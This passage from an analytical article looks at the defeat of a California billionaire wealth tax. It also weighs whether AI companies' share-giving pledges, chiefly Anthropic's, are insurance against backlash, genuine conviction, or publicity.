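Many opponents were not billionaires. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed the tax, as did the California Teachers Association and the state's Planned Parenthood organisation. Newsom warned that rich residents would leave and that the measure would not help with housing, childcare or education. He preferred a national tax on billionaires, which would be harder to escape by moving. The state Democratic Party and Sanders supported the measure.

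These divisions make it hard to say how much the money mattered. The economist John Matsusaka told Jefferson Public Radio that spending doesn't change people's core values, but can exploit uncertainty. When trusted Democrats disagreed about the tax, more voters may have listened to the arguments in the advertisements. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads a federation of unions that supported the tax, said the measure was harder to pass with the teachers and Planned Parenthood opposing it than it would have been against billionaires alone.

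Rich people who expect a heavy tax sometimes have reason to support a lighter one. In June the union offered to reduce the rate to 2 percent, but Newsom's office said the tax was still flawed, and the talks failed. A person with $20 billion would have paid about $400 million at the lower rate and $1 billion at the higher one. Assuming campaigning made no difference, that person should have preferred the lighter tax whenever the heavier one had more than a 40 percent chance of passing. But a successful campaign could prevent both taxes for much less money.

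A billionaire might also have doubted that the tax would be the last. Its supporters could call it a one-time tax, but they could not stop future voters from approving another, which is the commitment problem with the roles reversed. Proposition 42 partly solves this problem for the rich by stopping the state legislature from passing a wealth tax, but the healthcare union has said it may bring a new proposal to voters in 2028.

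### Insurance, conviction or publicity

The AI companies made their offers while many Americans were turning against the technology. A Pew survey in June found that 71 percent of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 percent in 2024. In another poll, reported by The National, about 73 percent of voters opposed data centres in their communities. Basu's *AI billionaires brace for populist backlash over wealth inequality and job displacement* describes technology billionaires who are preparing for such a backlash.

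The pledges could therefore be a form of insurance, mainly against new laws. If Sanders's bill would take half of Anthropic, giving away 5 percent would pay for itself only if it reduced the chance of the bill passing by about 10 percentage points. A smaller reduction would be enough if Anthropic spent the money on things it would have paid for anyway.

Anthropic would pay the whole cost of this insurance, while other AI companies would share the benefit. Its rivals therefore have a reason to free ride, and fear of the bill is a weaker explanation for a large pledge by one company. A pledge might also buy goodwill for Anthropic alone, such as better relations with officials or employees.

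Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's founders are acting from conviction. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, recalls that when he and Amodei were doctoral students with little money to give, they discussed which charities did the most good. The founders also pledged most of their shares before the company announced its fund. But Kaplan told this story in 2025, when he was a senior executive, and the founders can revoke their pledges, which cost them little until they carry them out.

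Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Stricter rules would cost Anthropic money, so the donation is consistent with a sincere belief that AI is dangerous. The donation could also be in Anthropic's interest, because a law would make its competitors pay for precautions that Anthropic might otherwise have to take alone.

The timing of Anthropic's fund suggests that publicity was a motive. The company announced the fund eight days before it published its filing for the share sale and a month before the sale. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of AI companies, accused Anthropic of courting the public while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales, gave a less cynical reason, that investors should know about a large planned gift before they buy.

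A share sale cannot explain Musk's promise in the same way, because SpaceX had already sold shares to the public in June. He responded to a rival's announcement within a day or so, which suggests he was competing for public approval. He had also tended to avoid traditional philanthropy, so a gift of shares may suit him better than a foundation.

The next two years should provide better evidence of motive. If Anthropic mainly wanted publicity for its share sale, it has less reason to publish strict rules for the fund now that the sale is over. If it wanted insurance, it should become less generous if public anger fades or Sanders's bill loses support. If the founders give away most of their shares once they can sell them, even if political pressure has eased, that would be strong evidence of conviction.

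Earlier pledges of this kind give some reason for caution. In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan pledged 99 percent of their Facebook shares to an LLC, and donors can keep control of most of such a fortune for decades. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give nearly everything away. He expects AI donors to feel more urgency, because they believe the technology could bring great harm as well as great benefits.

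### Why California's vote is a weak test of the models

California's billionaires faced an election rather than a threat of revolution, and if they lost it, they would have had to pay 5 percent of their wealth. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model predicts that an elite in this position will try to keep its money, and the campaign against Proposition 40 is consistent with that prediction. But the campaign doesn't favor their model over the simpler explanation that rich people dislike taxes.

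The result is harder to reconcile with the 2000 model's account of democracy. In that model, a poor majority with the vote chooses the highest tax that will still raise money. In California, most voters rejected a tax that hardly any of them would have paid. They may have believed that billionaires would leave, which the model allows for. They may also have been persuaded by advertising or politicians they trusted, which the model leaves out.

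Californians still supported some higher taxes on the rich. In the same election, about 60 percent of them voted to make higher income tax rates permanent for people earning more than about $371,000. Washington's voters upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's adopted higher rates for people with high incomes. Opponents spent far less on those two measures. The technology founders surveyed in 2017 also supported higher taxes on large incomes.

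A single state is also unusually easy to leave. Brin could move to Nevada without changing his citizenship or selling his Google shares, but a national tax would be much harder to avoid. Rich people might respond to a national tax by spending more on resistance, because they would have no easy alternative, or by accepting a moderate tax, because they would have fewer ways to escape a heavy one.

The California campaign also provides no evidence about the 2026 automation model, in which owners choose between redistribution and repression. Testing that model would require a case in which AI had displaced many workers and the government had to respond to a serious threat of revolt. Researchers could test the older theory sooner by following the same donors for several years to see whether they become more willing to accept taxes after strikes, riots or other signs of danger.
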